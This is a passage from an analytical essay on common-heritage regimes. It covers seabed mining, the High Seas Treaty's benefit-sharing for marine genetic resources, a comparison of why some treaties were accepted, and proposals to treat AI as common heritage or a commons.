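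### Whether humankind benefits from mining at all

The founders of the regime argued about who should profit from the seabed, and hardly anyone proposed leaving it unmined. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries, over a quarter of the membership, supported a moratorium or a "precautionary pause" on mining, usually until scientists know much more about the damage it would do. They include Brazil, France, Germany, Palau and several states that had only just joined, such as Mauritius, Mozambique and Romania. Surangel Whipps, the president of Palau, told the Assembly that "wisdom demands patience" where harm may be irreversible.

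Nauru replied that a moratorium has no basis in UNCLOS. The treaty does provide for mining and never mentions a general pause. But it also requires effective protection of the marine environment, and it does not oblige a government to accept rules that it believes would fail to provide this. States could lawfully refuse to agree on the code for years, but refusing to consider a valid application under the two-year rule would be much harder to defend.

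The evidence of harm is serious but uneven. The International Union for Conservation of Nature reported that 62 percent of the molluscs it had assessed from hydrothermal vents face extinction because of possible mining. The metal at vents is in sulphide deposits, whereas the first mines would probably collect nodules from flat plains far away. The main problem on the plains is that scientists know little about the species there, how far the sediment would drift or whether the ecosystem would recover.

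Supporters of mining argue that the world needs nickel and cobalt for batteries, that mines on land do damage too, and that poor countries have waited half a century for a return. Uganda said the rules are meant to enable mining, not to defer it indefinitely. The argument about poor countries has weakened, given the forecasts that compensation could use up the revenue. The comparison with mining on land is stronger, but it holds only if seabed metal would replace metal from land rather than add to the supply.

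A pause keeps both options open, because people can mine the nodules later but cannot replace them once mined, as they grow only a few millimetres in a million years. This is a good argument for waiting if everyone waits, but the 46 governments can restrain only themselves and, through the Council, the Authority. If the United States issues a permit, members who oppose mining will have to decide whether to finish the code, which would give companies a lawful alternative with environmental limits, or to hold out and try to deny the American licensee ships and customers.

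## Genetic resources under the High Seas Treaty

The International Seabed Authority governs minerals but not the animals and microbes that live among them. No regime for sharing the genes of those organisms existed until the High Seas Treaty came into force on 17 January 2026. The treaty, which lawyers call the BBNJ Agreement (for "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction"), covers both the high seas and the Area. Commonwealth Secretariat (2026) lists its four subjects: marine genetic resources, protected areas and similar measures, environmental impact assessments, and training and technology for developing countries.

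A marine genetic resource is material from a marine plant, animal or microbe whose genes have actual or potential value. For example, a bacterium from a hot vent on the ocean floor may make an enzyme that survives industrial processes hot enough to destroy ordinary enzymes. The treaty also covers "digital sequence information". It does not define the term, which includes at least genetic code stored as data. Once scientists publish the code, any laboratory can download it and make the gene without a sample from the ocean. This information can therefore be copied without being used up, unlike a seabed nodule or a position in orbit.

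### Common heritage or freedom of the high seas

Scientists first saw animals living at deep-sea vents in 1977, when the negotiations on UNCLOS were well under way. The finished text defined the resources of the Area as minerals and did not mention genes.

Developing countries argued that genetic resources were common heritage. The UN's 1970 declaration had given that status to the Area "and its resources", without limiting it to minerals. Few poor countries had deep-sea research ships or biotechnology companies. Industrial countries, including the United States and Japan, held that anything UNCLOS had left out of its mining rules fell under the freedom of the high seas. Under that interpretation, whoever collected a sponge could study it and patent what they found without owing anyone anything. Industrial countries also feared that permits and royalties would discourage research, since nobody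 knows in advance which organisms will be valuable.

The industrial countries had the better argument about the mining rules, because the definition is explicit. But that doesn't mean states had agreed to let anyone take genes without obligation, since UNCLOS doesn't mention genes. Treating the seabed and the water above it differently was also impractical, because the same microbe may live in both.

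Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026) traces the talks to a working group that the UN General Assembly set up in 2004. In 2011 the group agreed to handle the four subjects as a package, so governments that mainly wanted marine reserves also had to agree on how to share benefits. Even so, a session meant to finish the treaty ended in August 2022 without agreement on money, patents or the mechanism for sharing benefits. Negotiators finished the text in March 2023, after more than 36 hours of closed-door consultations, and adopted it on 19 June.

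The negotiators ended the dispute by naming both principles. Article 7 requires the parties to be guided by the common heritage of humankind "which is set out in the Convention", meaning UNCLOS, and by the freedom of marine scientific research and the other freedoms of the high seas. It doesn't rank them, and the treaty never states that genetic resources are common heritage. Developing countries can argue that the principle would have no place in a biodiversity treaty unless it applied to biodiversity, and industrial countries can reply that UNCLOS sets it out only for minerals.

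The treaty's detailed rules combine the freedom of the high seas with the common heritage principle. Scientists and companies may collect genetic resources without anyone's permission, but no state may claim sovereignty over them, and the parties must share the benefits.

### From the ship to the public database

Suppose a Norwegian research ship plans to collect sponges from a seamount in the middle of the Atlantic. Norway has to notify the Clearing-House Mechanism, a public online platform, which issues a batch identifier. This code is supposed to stay with the samples, and with any genetic sequences scientists read from them, for as long as anyone uses them.

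| Stage | Deadline | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before the voyage | Six months ahead, or as early as possible | Notice of the place, dates, aims and sponsors, and of openings for scientists from developing countries |
| After collection | Within a year | Notice of the exact locations and of where the samples and sequences are or will be |
| Research on the material | Within three years of its start | Samples and sequences in publicly accessible collections and databases |
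| Results | When available | Notice of publications, patents and products, and of sales if known |
| Access by others | Every two years | A summary report from each collection or database |

Public access can come with fees and conditions. A museum may charge reasonable costs and refuse to let a researcher destroy its last specimen, but developing countries can get preferential terms. Access to a preserved sponge and its genetic sequence may be the treaty's most useful benefit for a university without a ship.

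Nobody can refuse permission for the Norwegian voyage, and no inspector checks what the ship brings back. *The Novel Notification Information System for Marine Genetic Resources* calls the system "light touch" and finds many open questions about how it will work, including who must file the notice when a ship carries scientists from several countries. CETAF's *BBNJ Implementation on MGR and DSI* (2026), a presentation for European natural history collections, suggests that the country whose flag the ship flies may have to file it, but calls the agreement unclear.

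By default, the treaty's rules also apply to new research on samples that scientists collected before it came into force, but a party can opt out of this when it joins. Belgium has done so, according to the UN Treaty Collection. If other countries with large collections do the same, the rules will not cover decades of stored samples.

### Value made inside national borders

The Authority can control mining because a miner must work at a fixed site for years and bring up thousands of tonnes of ore, whereas a biologist may need only one small sample. The sample becomes valuable later, in laboratories, patent offices and factories on national territory, where no international body has the power to demand a share.

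The University of New South Wales (UNSW 2025) uses cytarabine to illustrate the problem. In 1969 it became the first cancer drug from a marine source to win American approval. The discovery began with a Caribbean sponge, but Caribbean scientists had no part in collecting it, isolating its compounds or developing the drug. Chemists could make the drug synthetically, so manufacturers did not have to go back to the sponge. The example shows how the value of a marine resource can leave the region it came from, although nothing suggests that this sponge came from the high seas.

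Sequences are even harder to trace. The main public databases in Europe, Japan and the United States copy one another's entries daily, so a sequence that the Norwegians deposit in Europe soon appears on an American server. A company might compare it with a million others and develop an enzyme that combines features of several. It might then be unable to work out how much of its profit came from one voyage, even if it tried. A company that wanted to hide the sequence's origin could drop the batch identifier.

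Outsiders do less damage here than in mining because genetic sequences can be copied. If an American company downloads a sequence, everyone else can still use it, whereas nodules it mines without the Authority's permission are no longer available to anyone else. However, a patent can stop others from using an invention based on the sequence, and the treaty has no rules on patents beyond asking parties to report them.

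### A payment that does not depend on profits

The negotiators therefore separated payment from proof of use. Under Article 14, each developed country that joins must pay into a special fund every year, whether or not its companies have earned anything from the high seas. The amount is half of what the country owes towards the treaty's own running costs:

special fund payment = 50% × the country's share of the core budget × the core budget

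The parties have not adopted a budget or a scale for dividing it among themselves. The draft financial rules base each party's share on its share of the UN budget, with a minimum of 0.001 percent and a maximum of 22 percent.

Suppose, for illustration, that the core budget is $10 million a year. Germany pays just under 6 percent of the UN's regular budget, but its share here would probably be higher because some large contributors to the UN have not joined the treaty. At an assumed 8 percent, Germany would owe $800,000 towards running costs and another $400,000 to the special fund. If developed countries together paid 60 percent of the core budget, the fund would receive $3 million a year.

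China pays about a fifth of the UN's regular budget, but it considers itself a developing country, and the treaty does not define "developed". China would therefore pay its full share of the treaty's running costs but probably would not have to contribute to the special fund.

The payments will continue until the parties adopt a new system. Article 14 suggests payments when a product reaches a certain stage, a percentage of sales, or a fee based on a country's overall use of genetic resources. The parties must try for consensus, but three-quarters of those voting can adopt a new system. If 100 parties voted, 26 could therefore block it. A country that needed time to adapt could keep making the old payments for up to four years before switching to the new system.

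A fee on overall activity would also avoid the need for tracing. In 2024, parties to a separate treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, agreed to a version of this for genetic sequence data generally. Large companies in industries that depend on such data should pay 1 percent of profits or 0.1 percent of revenue into a common fund, but the payments are voluntary. The High Seas Treaty puts a firmer obligation on governments and none directly on companies. Its weakness is that a company could make a fortune from a deep-sea enzyme without raising its country's contribution, which taxpayers would cover.

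### Who has joined

Governments have joined quickly. The treaty reached the sixty ratifications it needed to enter into force on 19 September 2025, two years after it opened for signature, according to the *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker* of the High Seas Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for the treaty. UNCLOS took nearly eleven years to reach sixty. *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026), also from the Alliance, reports that Germany, Canada and Australia were among the countries that brought the total to 100 in September 2026.

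Which countries have joined the High Seas Treaty matters more than how many. Nearly all the countries that brought UNCLOS into force were developing ones, whereas this treaty's parties include countries with the ships and laboratories to exploit genetic resources. The Environmental Law Institute's *Charting New Waters* (2026) lists China, France, Japan and Norway among the 86 parties in March 2026.

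The United States signed the treaty in 2023 but has not ratified it. It could join without joining UNCLOS, as Türkiye has done. *The UN Is Drawing Lines on the High Seas* (Terrell, 2026), an article in a conservative American magazine, points out that China will help write the rules while the United States can only observe until it ratifies. American laboratories have no duty to report what they do with high seas material, and the American government owes the fund nothing. Russia refused to join the consensus on the text in 2023, saying the text undermined existing agreements, and has not signed.

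Some supporters of the treaty may also miss the first votes. Walters (2026) reports in *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas* that South Africa signed in June 2025 but will probably not ratify in time to vote when the first conference opens in New York in January 2027.

### What the first conference will have to settle

The parties have not yet met as a decision-making body. A preparatory commission, which could only make recommendations, held its last session in March and April 2026. It recommended that a 35-member committee design the special fund and submit a founding document to the second conference. It also agreed on a draft arrangement with the Global Environment Facility, an existing international fund that will provide some of the money, and asked for a working prototype of the Clearing-House Mechanism before January.

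China, Chile and Belgium have offered to host the treaty's secretariat, in Xiamen, Valparaíso and Brussels respectively. If the conference cannot agree on a host, it will choose one by secret ballot, and the winner will need a two-thirds majority. China's bid suggests that it sees the treaty as a way to gain influence. Hosting would give it some prestige, but the parties would still make the decisions.

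The commission left the conference's rules of procedure unfinished, along with parts of the rules on finance and expert committees. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, many of the arguments came from older disputes that had nothing to do with the ocean. Many delegates also wanted one government's objection to be enough to exclude a scientific body or campaign group, while others wanted to require objections from two-thirds of the parties. The first rule would make it easy for a government to exclude its critics. That would weaken outside scrutiny, which Buchanan and Keohane treat as the basis for much of an institution's legitimacy.

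### Whether enough money will flow

Critics have good reason to doubt that the payments are large enough. In the example above, $3 million divided among sixty developing countries would give each $50,000 a year, less than many research posts cost. The compulsory payments can never exceed half the core budget, however the parties divide the shares. Tying the payments to the budget also gives rich countries a reason to keep the secretariat small, because each extra dollar they owe towards running costs adds $1.50 to their total bill.

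If the United States joined the treaty with a 22 percent share of the same $10 million budget, it would pay $1.1 million into the fund. The other countries' shares would fall, however, and if they fell in proportion, the fund's income would rise only from $3 million to about $3.4 million.

IISD, a Canadian research institute, calls the treaty's financial provisions "largely aspirational until operationalized" and wants more funding sources. UNSW (2026) warns that badly designed funds can take years to start working. Developing countries had raised the same worry in August 2025. According to the South Centre (2025), their own intergovernmental think tank, they demanded arrangements that were well resourced and fair, "not just technical architectures on paper".

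The best reply is that the special fund will receive some money even if nobody ever sells a product. According to IUCN (2025), the budget will give the fund a specific amount from the start. Royalties alone might have produced nothing for many years, as has happened with seabed minerals. IUCN's *Operationalising the BBNJ Financial Mechanism* (2026) adds that the Global Environment Facility and voluntary donors will supply further money, and that the parties can set a fundraising goal for 2030.

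This reply shows that the payments are certain, but not that they will be large, because donations and goals are not obligations. It also does not settle whether the money is owed to developing countries as a share. Rich countries must pay, so it is not charity, but the fund will support conservation, training and technology according to need, and no developing country can claim a fixed amount. Industrial countries avoided a royalty, while developing countries secured a compulsory payment that does not depend on proof of profit. If a deep-sea gene becomes very profitable, developing countries will need a three-quarters vote to claim more.

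## Why some of these regimes were accepted and others were not

The High Seas Treaty gained 100 parties in just over three years, even though it requires its rich members to pay. The Moon Agreement, which has never cost its members anything, has 17 parties after more than four decades. The table compares both with the other regimes. Here, a "capable state" is one that could exploit the place or resource at the time, or expected to be able to soon.

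| Regime | Year | Drafted by | Who votes | Forbidden | Shared | Capable states outside | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | Twelve states active there | The 29 parties with recognised research, by consensus | Military bases, weapons tests, new claims | Scientific results | None of note | In force, 58 parties |
| Intelsat | 1964 | United States and allies | Members, mostly by investment | Very little | Satellite service; earnings by investment | Soviet Union | Privatised in 2001 |
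| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | UN committee of 28, led by the superpowers | Nobody, as it has no governing body | Claims to territory, nuclear weapons in orbit | A general promise of benefit | None | In force, 118 parties |
| Moon Agreement | 1979 | UN committee of 47 | Left for later | Owning land or resources in place | Mining benefits, terms left for later | United States, Russia, China | In force, 17 parties |
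| Part XI of UNCLOS | 1982 | UN conference | All members in the Assembly, 36 in the Council | Mining without the ISA's permission | Revenue, mine sites, technology | Nearly all industrial states | Never operated as written |
| Antarctic minerals convention | 1988 | Antarctic voting states | A commission, by consensus on opening areas | Mining without permission | Nothing guaranteed to outsiders | Australia and France | Never in force |
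| 1994 Agreement | 1994 | UN consultations with both sides | As in 1982, but four chambers can block | Mining without the ISA's permission | Revenue, mine sites | United States | In force, no mine yet |
| High Seas Treaty | 2023 | UN conference | All parties | Sovereignty over genetic resources | Samples, data, payments from rich members | United States, Russia | In force, 100 parties |

### Four kinds of success

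UNCLOS has about three times as many members as the Antarctic Treaty, but the Antarctic Treaty has done better at including the states most able to act in the area it governs. All the major states that operate in Antarctica belong to it, while the United States, the state best placed to mine the seabed, has not joined UNCLOS.

Ranking the regimes by compliance gives a different order. The Moon Agreement's parties have complied perfectly with its mining rules because none of them has been able to mine. The Outer Space Treaty's record is more significant, since the superpowers could have put nuclear weapons in orbit and, as far as anyone knows, did not.

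A regime can also be judged by whether it survives a challenge. The Antarctic voting states kept their power despite Malaysia's campaign at the UN, and the Outer Space Treaty was not changed by the equatorial states' claim to the geostationary orbit. Part XI did much worse, because its opponents had most of its economic rules rewritten before it came into operation. The ISA now faces a second challenge from one of those opponents, the United States.

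Intelsat delivered the most tangible benefits, although it was the one regime that never claimed to govern a resource for mankind. It gave countries that could not launch a satellite a telephone and television network they could use at the same rates as everyone else. The ISA has provided training places and data about the deep ocean, but no money.

Governments' assessments of their own treaties should be treated with caution. *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement* (Selin and Selin, 2026) examines how the parties to seven treaties on ozone, chemicals, mercury and climate assess whether those treaties work. It concludes that such assessments are political processes, in which governments choose the indicators and decide how to respond to the results. The ISA's members have again postponed their general review, so they do not yet have even this kind of assessment.

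### Whether compliance shows that a treaty works

Near-universal compliance can mean that a treaty is effective or that it requires very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) against scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and that lapses usually come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed conditions. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but thought it showed little, because states choose which treaties to make and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

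Downs and colleagues compared treaties to school orchestras. Suppose a school board member hears equally few mistakes at concerts in two districts, although one district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The number of mistakes doesn't show that rehearsals are useless, because the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. Downs and colleagues call the difficulty of a treaty its depth, meaning the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

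Treaties that require larger changes from their members need stronger enforcement. In one model, two countries each charge a tariff of 100 percent. If they agree to cut it by 5 percent, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. As the cuts get larger, the gains from cheating grow faster than the gains from cooperating, so retaliation has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

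Most of the rules that states have kept in these regimes barely constrained them when they signed. Nobody was mining in Antarctica when mining was banned there in 1991, and no government had a base on the Moon to give up. Part XI required much more, and the industrial states stayed out. The ban on military bases in Antarctica probably constrained states more than the mining and Moon rules did, given how widely the superpowers were deploying forces elsewhere, though nobody can know what they would have built there. How much a rule constrains a state can also change after it signs. The promise not to claim the Moon constrained the United States more after it had landed there than when it signed, and a measure based on conditions at signing would miss this.

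*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, is the broadest statistical test. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured treaties' effects. His co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The team put the results on a common scale and checked whether each kind of treaty had moved outcomes in the intended direction.

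Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance had measurable effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had none overall. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, and treaties from larger negotiating forums tended to achieve less.

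These results are discouraging for the regimes in the table, most of which have no such penalties. But failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. The method also works far better for treaties with countable aims, such as reducing child labour, than for a treaty whose main achievement may be preventing a war. The link with enforcement could partly reflect which governments were willing to accept penalties. Small membership doesn't clearly explain success either, since the World Trade Organization, one of the forums whose treaties did well, has more than 160 members.

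Poirier and Hoffman also report larger effects around the time of signature than after ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiating may change governments' behaviour. Another possible explanation, based on Downs and colleagues' argument, is that governments sign when they are about to change anyway. Van Elteren cites a possible example, a 1985 protocol on sulphur dioxide. The states that ratified it cut their emissions, but researchers could not attribute the cuts to the protocol.

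Newer research is somewhat more encouraging. Böhmelt, in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (2026), asked whether environmental organisations that meet their own goals improve the environment or have merely set easy goals. Across six organisations from 2008 to 2018, better performance was associated with cleaner air in the countries they served, especially when the organisation was more independent of governments. But the difference was small, with predicted fine-particle pollution only about 3 percent lower at the best performance than at the worst. These organisations also have donors and target countries, so the result is poor evidence about whether a treaty can restrain a great power.

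Other researchers doubt that demanding treaties necessarily drive members away. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017), in *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, found that specific obligations reduce participation but that monitoring and enforcement do not. Offers of assistance increase participation, and procedures for settling disputes usually do too. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* notes that the few studies comparing treaties by their number of founding members find little evidence that treaties with more founding members demand less. It also cites an argument that the trade-off should disappear if members can set their policies at different levels.

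The High Seas Treaty fits these findings fairly well, since it offers assistance and requires payments to its special fund only from developed members. Part XI also offered assistance, and developing countries ratified it, but the states that would have had to provide the assistance stayed out. Research that counts members can easily miss this problem because it gives the United States the same weight as any other country.

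### Five explanations and their hardest cases

The explanation that regimes were accepted when capable states were inside them is almost circular if "inside" means having joined, because it leaves open why those states joined. If it means having helped to write the rules, the Antarctic minerals convention is strong evidence against it. Australia and France were among the voting states that agreed on the convention's text, but they then refused to join it. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union sat on the committee that approved the Moon Agreement, and neither joined it.

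A government can accept a treaty text in negotiations and then decline to ratify it once voters, ministers or lobbyists consider the burdens it would impose. In *Contesting an International Environmental Agreement*, Cole, Lake and Zissimos model ratification as a contest between lobbies for and against it. The lobbies' incentives depend partly on whether they expect other countries to ratify. The Moon Agreement faced a similar problem, as Venezuela said it was waiting for the United States.

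Intelsat prospered without the Soviet Union, whose absence did it little harm. By contrast, a state that stays out of the seabed regime can take nodules that the ISA meant to share. A regime therefore mainly needs ratification by the states that could wreck it, and including them in the negotiations doesn't guarantee that they will ratify.

**Agreeing on rules before a resource became valuable did not guarantee their acceptance.** Governments might be more generous before they know who will profit, but the Moon Agreement failed even though nobody could mine the Moon in 1979, and nobody is doing so commercially now. Its opponents already expected mining to become valuable, and the seabed draft gave them a good idea of the terms they might face. Part XI also came before any mining, after Pardo's enormous figures had encouraged hopes of a fortune. Compromise became easier around 1990, when commercial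 seabed mining looked decades away.

How valuable states expect a resource to be matters more than when they negotiate, though they can still agree when they have a fairly clear idea of its value. Intelsat's founders, for example, wrote its rules only months before its first satellite entered service, when they could already forecast its traffic.

**Governments accepted duties to abstain more readily than duties to redistribute.** They accepted the rule against claiming the Moon and the ban on Antarctic mining, while the sharing clauses of the Moon Agreement and Part XI helped to drive capable states away. The High Seas Treaty fits this explanation least well, because its developed members must pay every year whether or not they profit. But the sums are modest and predictable, and will probably be far smaller than the loans and guarantees that Part XI required for the Enterprise's first mine.

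Abstaining can also be a sacrifice. India's attempt to ban conventional weapons in space failed, probably because the superpowers wanted to keep that option. The size and certainty of the sacrifice thus seem to explain acceptance better than whether a regime requires states to contribute something or to abstain from something.

**Voting power depended on contribution.** Intelsat and the Antarctic Treaty both had this rule, and the chambers of the 1994 Agreement had a similar effect. The High Seas Treaty has no such rule, yet China, France, Germany and Japan joined it. They could probably accept this because its conference has much less power over their companies and cannot stop a research voyage. Under the 1982 seabed rules, by contrast, a company could have lost its mine if its government lost a vote.

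The minerals convention does not fit this explanation either, because it kept power with the states active in Antarctica and still collapsed. The United States is another counterexample, because it could claim a reserved seat on the ISA's Council but has not joined. Weighted votes may be necessary when a body can impose large costs, but they have not been enough to secure acceptance.

**Terms could be revised.** A revision clause attracts states that expect to gain bargaining power and worries those that expect to lose it. The promise of revision helped Intelsat, because the Europeans would probably not have accepted the 1964 terms permanently. But the failed treaties, the Moon Agreement and Part XI, also provided for review conferences, so the possibility of revision cannot by itself explain success. The review conference in Part XI was among the main American objections.

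States that fear revision usually want a veto or a right to withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None of these agreements specifies conditions that would end the whole treaty, and most of their exit provisions cover withdrawal by a single state.

The Antarctic Treaty has lasted longest, although its basic terms are among the hardest to change. Its voting states often revise minor rules, but mainly when a review is due. Van Elteren found that, of the site management plans they adopted between 1995 and 2012, 54 percent were first changed or replaced after five years, when a review was due. Regular reviews can therefore keep technical rules current without changing the treaty's basic terms.

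A narrower explanation is that capable states joined when they could estimate what a regime would require of them and block large increases in those requirements. This fits most of the cases, including Antarctica, Intelsat and the Outer Space Treaty, and it explains why the same states avoided the Moon Agreement and the original Part XI. It does not explain Australia's rejection of the minerals convention, which owed more to public opinion and territorial pride. It also does not explain why the United States has stayed out of the 1994 Agreement, which met most of its objections.

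### Speaking for everyone and having the power to act

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that villagers who share a pasture or irrigation system can write and enforce their own rules. As van Elteren points out, villagers can watch each other directly, whereas states are very unequal, act on behalf of their own populations and cannot expel a member that breaks the rules. The villagers who depend on a pasture are also largely the people who can damage it, while nearly everyone has a claim to the deep seabed but only a few countries have the machines to mine it.

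This creates a tension in every regime in the table. If all states take part, the regime has a better claim to represent mankind, but most of its members can neither exploit the resource nor stop others from doing so. A regime limited to capable states binds the countries that most need restraining, but the other states have not agreed to let them decide.

COPUOS, the UN's space committee, shows how including more countries can make a regime harder to run. It had 28 members when it drafted the Outer Space Treaty. It reached 110 when six countries joined in 2026, according to the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation that lists rapid growth among the strains on the committee's work. Because COPUOS decides by consensus, each new member is another government that can object. Environmental treaties have similar trouble. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*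 summarises a commentary by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater, who describe a pattern of many meetings and decisions with very little effect.

But small groups of states can deadlock too. The Antarctic Treaty has only 29 voting states, and two of them blocked the others from listing the emperor penguin. The Secure World Foundation also blames COPUOS's difficulties on tension between the major space powers, which would remain even if every small country left. Reducing the membership helps only if the remaining states want roughly the same thing.

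The ISA tries to include all its members while accommodating the powerful ones. Every member sits in its Assembly, and the chambers of its Council protect the states with the most at stake commercially. This compromise made many decisions easier to block than to take. Participation is also limited, since only about half the members sent delegates to the July 2026 Assembly, and an equal vote is of little use to a poor country that cannot afford to follow the negotiations.

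The division between capable states and the rest can change. India, which had once wanted the UN to discuss Antarctica, became a voting member of the Antarctic Treaty and then helped defend it against Malaysia. Voting rules based on contribution can adapt to such changes, as Intelsat's did, but they remain unfair to countries that have much at stake and never become rich enough to contribute.

### Acceptance by powerful states and legitimacy

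Critics from developing countries object that this comparison gives too much weight to what powerful states will accept. By that standard, the seabed regime improved in 1994 when poor countries lost their claims to interest-free loans and technology. If every concession to a rich country counts as an improvement, the country with the most power to refuse will always set the terms. Malaysia had made the same point about Antarctica when it said trustees could not appoint themselves.

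Weaker states' consent doesn't show that the terms were fair, because they may have had no better choice. Developing countries accepted the 1994 terms knowing that the alternative was a seabed authority with almost no money. Their acceptance is evidence only that membership was better than exclusion.

The same argument continues over space. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Re-emergence of Common Heritage of Humankind* suggests that the Artemis Accords could be seen as an attempt by the United States and other developed countries to weaken the principle's influence on space mining. It expects developing countries to press for benefit-sharing if mining begins. However, many developing countries have signed the Accords, which complicates this picture. Côte d'Ivoire joined COPUOS in 2026 and also signed the Accords, as NASA (2026) announced in September. A government may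 reasonably want both a voice at the UN and a connection with the United States, given its launch capability.

Realists, who think that power and interest drive international politics far more than law does, would reply that a right nobody can enforce brings poor countries nothing. Part XI entitled them to finance from states that had not joined and technology from companies those states controlled. The 1994 terms entitled them to less but made them more likely to receive it. On this view, rules last only while they suit the states able to break them, and negotiators who forget this will produce another treaty like the Moon Agreement, which the major space powers never ratified.

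The realists are right about which regimes can operate, but the ability to operate does not give a regime the right to rule, just as a gang may control a town without having any authority over it. Realists also understate how much powerful states have sometimes conceded. The United States gave up its voting majority in Intelsat, and rich countries accepted compulsory payments in the High Seas Treaty. Giving a powerful state what it wants also does not reliably secure its acceptance, as the American absence from UNCLOS shows. Developing countries therefore have good reason to bargain hard, and to be wary of giving up a claim in return for a powerful state's membership, which may never come.

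### What so few cases can prove

Eight regimes are too few to distinguish between five explanations, especially when several apply to the same regime. Capable states wrote the Antarctic Treaty early, limited its obligations mostly to things states must not do, and gave votes only to states active in Antarctica. The treaty's survival supports all these explanations equally, so it doesn't show which feature mattered most.

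The cases also influenced one another. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty. Opponents of the Moon Agreement used the seabed draft as their main evidence, and the Reagan administration then opposed both treaties. The failures of 1979 and 1982 may therefore be closer to one failure than two. Part XI and the 1994 Agreement are two versions of the same regime, and the states that run the Antarctic Treaty also produced the minerals convention.

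Changing American preferences could also explain much of the table. The United States proposed the Outer Space Treaty, founded Intelsat, and rejected the Moon Agreement and Part XI. The High Seas Treaty is evidence against this explanation because it came into force without the United States, but it is only one recent case. The table is also limited to negotiations that produced a text. It leaves out proposals that failed before that stage, such as Antigua and Barbuda's plan for an Antarctic authority, and a fair test of why regimes fail would need to include many more of them.

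The Moon Agreement shows that writing rules early does not guarantee acceptance, and the minerals convention shows that agreement among capable states does not guarantee it either. But the cases reviewed here cannot show how much each condition matters, or that a new treaty with the right features would succeed. The narrower explanation, that states accept regimes whose costs are predictable and limited, is especially suspect because it was fitted to these cases after the results were known. A better test would come if the High Seas Treaty's members voted by a three-quarters majority to impose much larger payments, and the rich members then had to decide whether to stay.

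## Whether AI can be treated as common heritage

The treaties compared so far govern places, or things in those places that nobody made. Companies build and sell AI, yet several writers have proposed treating it as common heritage or a commons. Some would change who owns AI, some would share the money it earns, and others mainly want governments to regulate it together.

### What each proposal would make common

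Tzimas (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the "International Law Supremacy" Principle*, expects AI to pass through three legal stages. Today's systems are legally things, and fully autonomous ones would eventually count as legal persons. In between, he suggests treating the systems and what they create as common heritage, so that no company or state could own them. His main reason is that a company deserves no patent on an invention its programming did not cause. He concedes that AI is hardly a space like the high seas, but thinks collective management, shared profits, peaceful use and open research would suit it.

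This argument is too broad. Developers of modern models rarely foresee particular outputs, but they pay for the chips and choose the training. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Tzimas's concern for the machines' growing autonomy, because collective ownership of something close to a person is hardly fairer to it than private ownership.

Khong and Mon (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*, make a narrower proposal. They describe AI as datasets, algorithms and the models these produce, and would remove intellectual property rights from the basic components so that anyone could experiment with them. A developer in a poor country could then build on a method that is now patented without risking a lawsuit. But companies would not have to reveal anything, so even if every AI patent lapsed, a developer could keep its best model from competitors by storing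 the weights on its own computers.

"Global commons" is usually a looser term than "common heritage". Gill (2021), who later became the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, wanted to treat data and AI as global commons because national efforts to govern them were fragmented. He recommended shared vocabulary and values, and public digital infrastructure. In *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health*, Creutzig, Denton and colleagues (2026) argue for coordinated regulation of AI's social, environmental and safety risks through its inputs of data, energy and computing power. They also want to limit AI agents, which act on their own. Neither proposal obviously requires a company to give up its models.

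Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, uses "commons" in Elinor Ostrom's stricter sense, for a resource that a community manages under its own rules. His examples include cooperatives that pool their members' data, and BigScience, a collaboration that used a public supercomputer to train openly licensed language models. These commons have definite members who decide who may use the resource, whereas common heritage would belong to everyone, including people who contribute nothing.

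### The claim from humanity's writings

Companies train language models on enormous collections of text, most of which other people wrote. Garrido-Merchán describes the training material as the textual and visual output of much of humanity. The argument is that humanity has a claim on a model if the model's abilities come largely from that material. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) argues that everyone should benefit equally from artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it would build on the entire history of human work.

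*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives five arguments that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. One appeals to what Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the global tree of knowledge, the collective practice through which people create knowledge. They distinguish the entitlement to benefit from a right to help govern the technology, though they think people probably have that right too.

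It is not clear why payment for training data should go to humanity as a whole. If a company copied a novel without permission, the novelist has the clearest complaint, and paying mankind would not settle it. People who write in English and spend a lot of time online also contributed far more than speakers of unwritten languages, who are often among the people a common heritage regime would be most intended to help. And since nearly every invention draws on earlier knowledge, the same reasoning would give humanity a share in nearly all of them, including aspirin.

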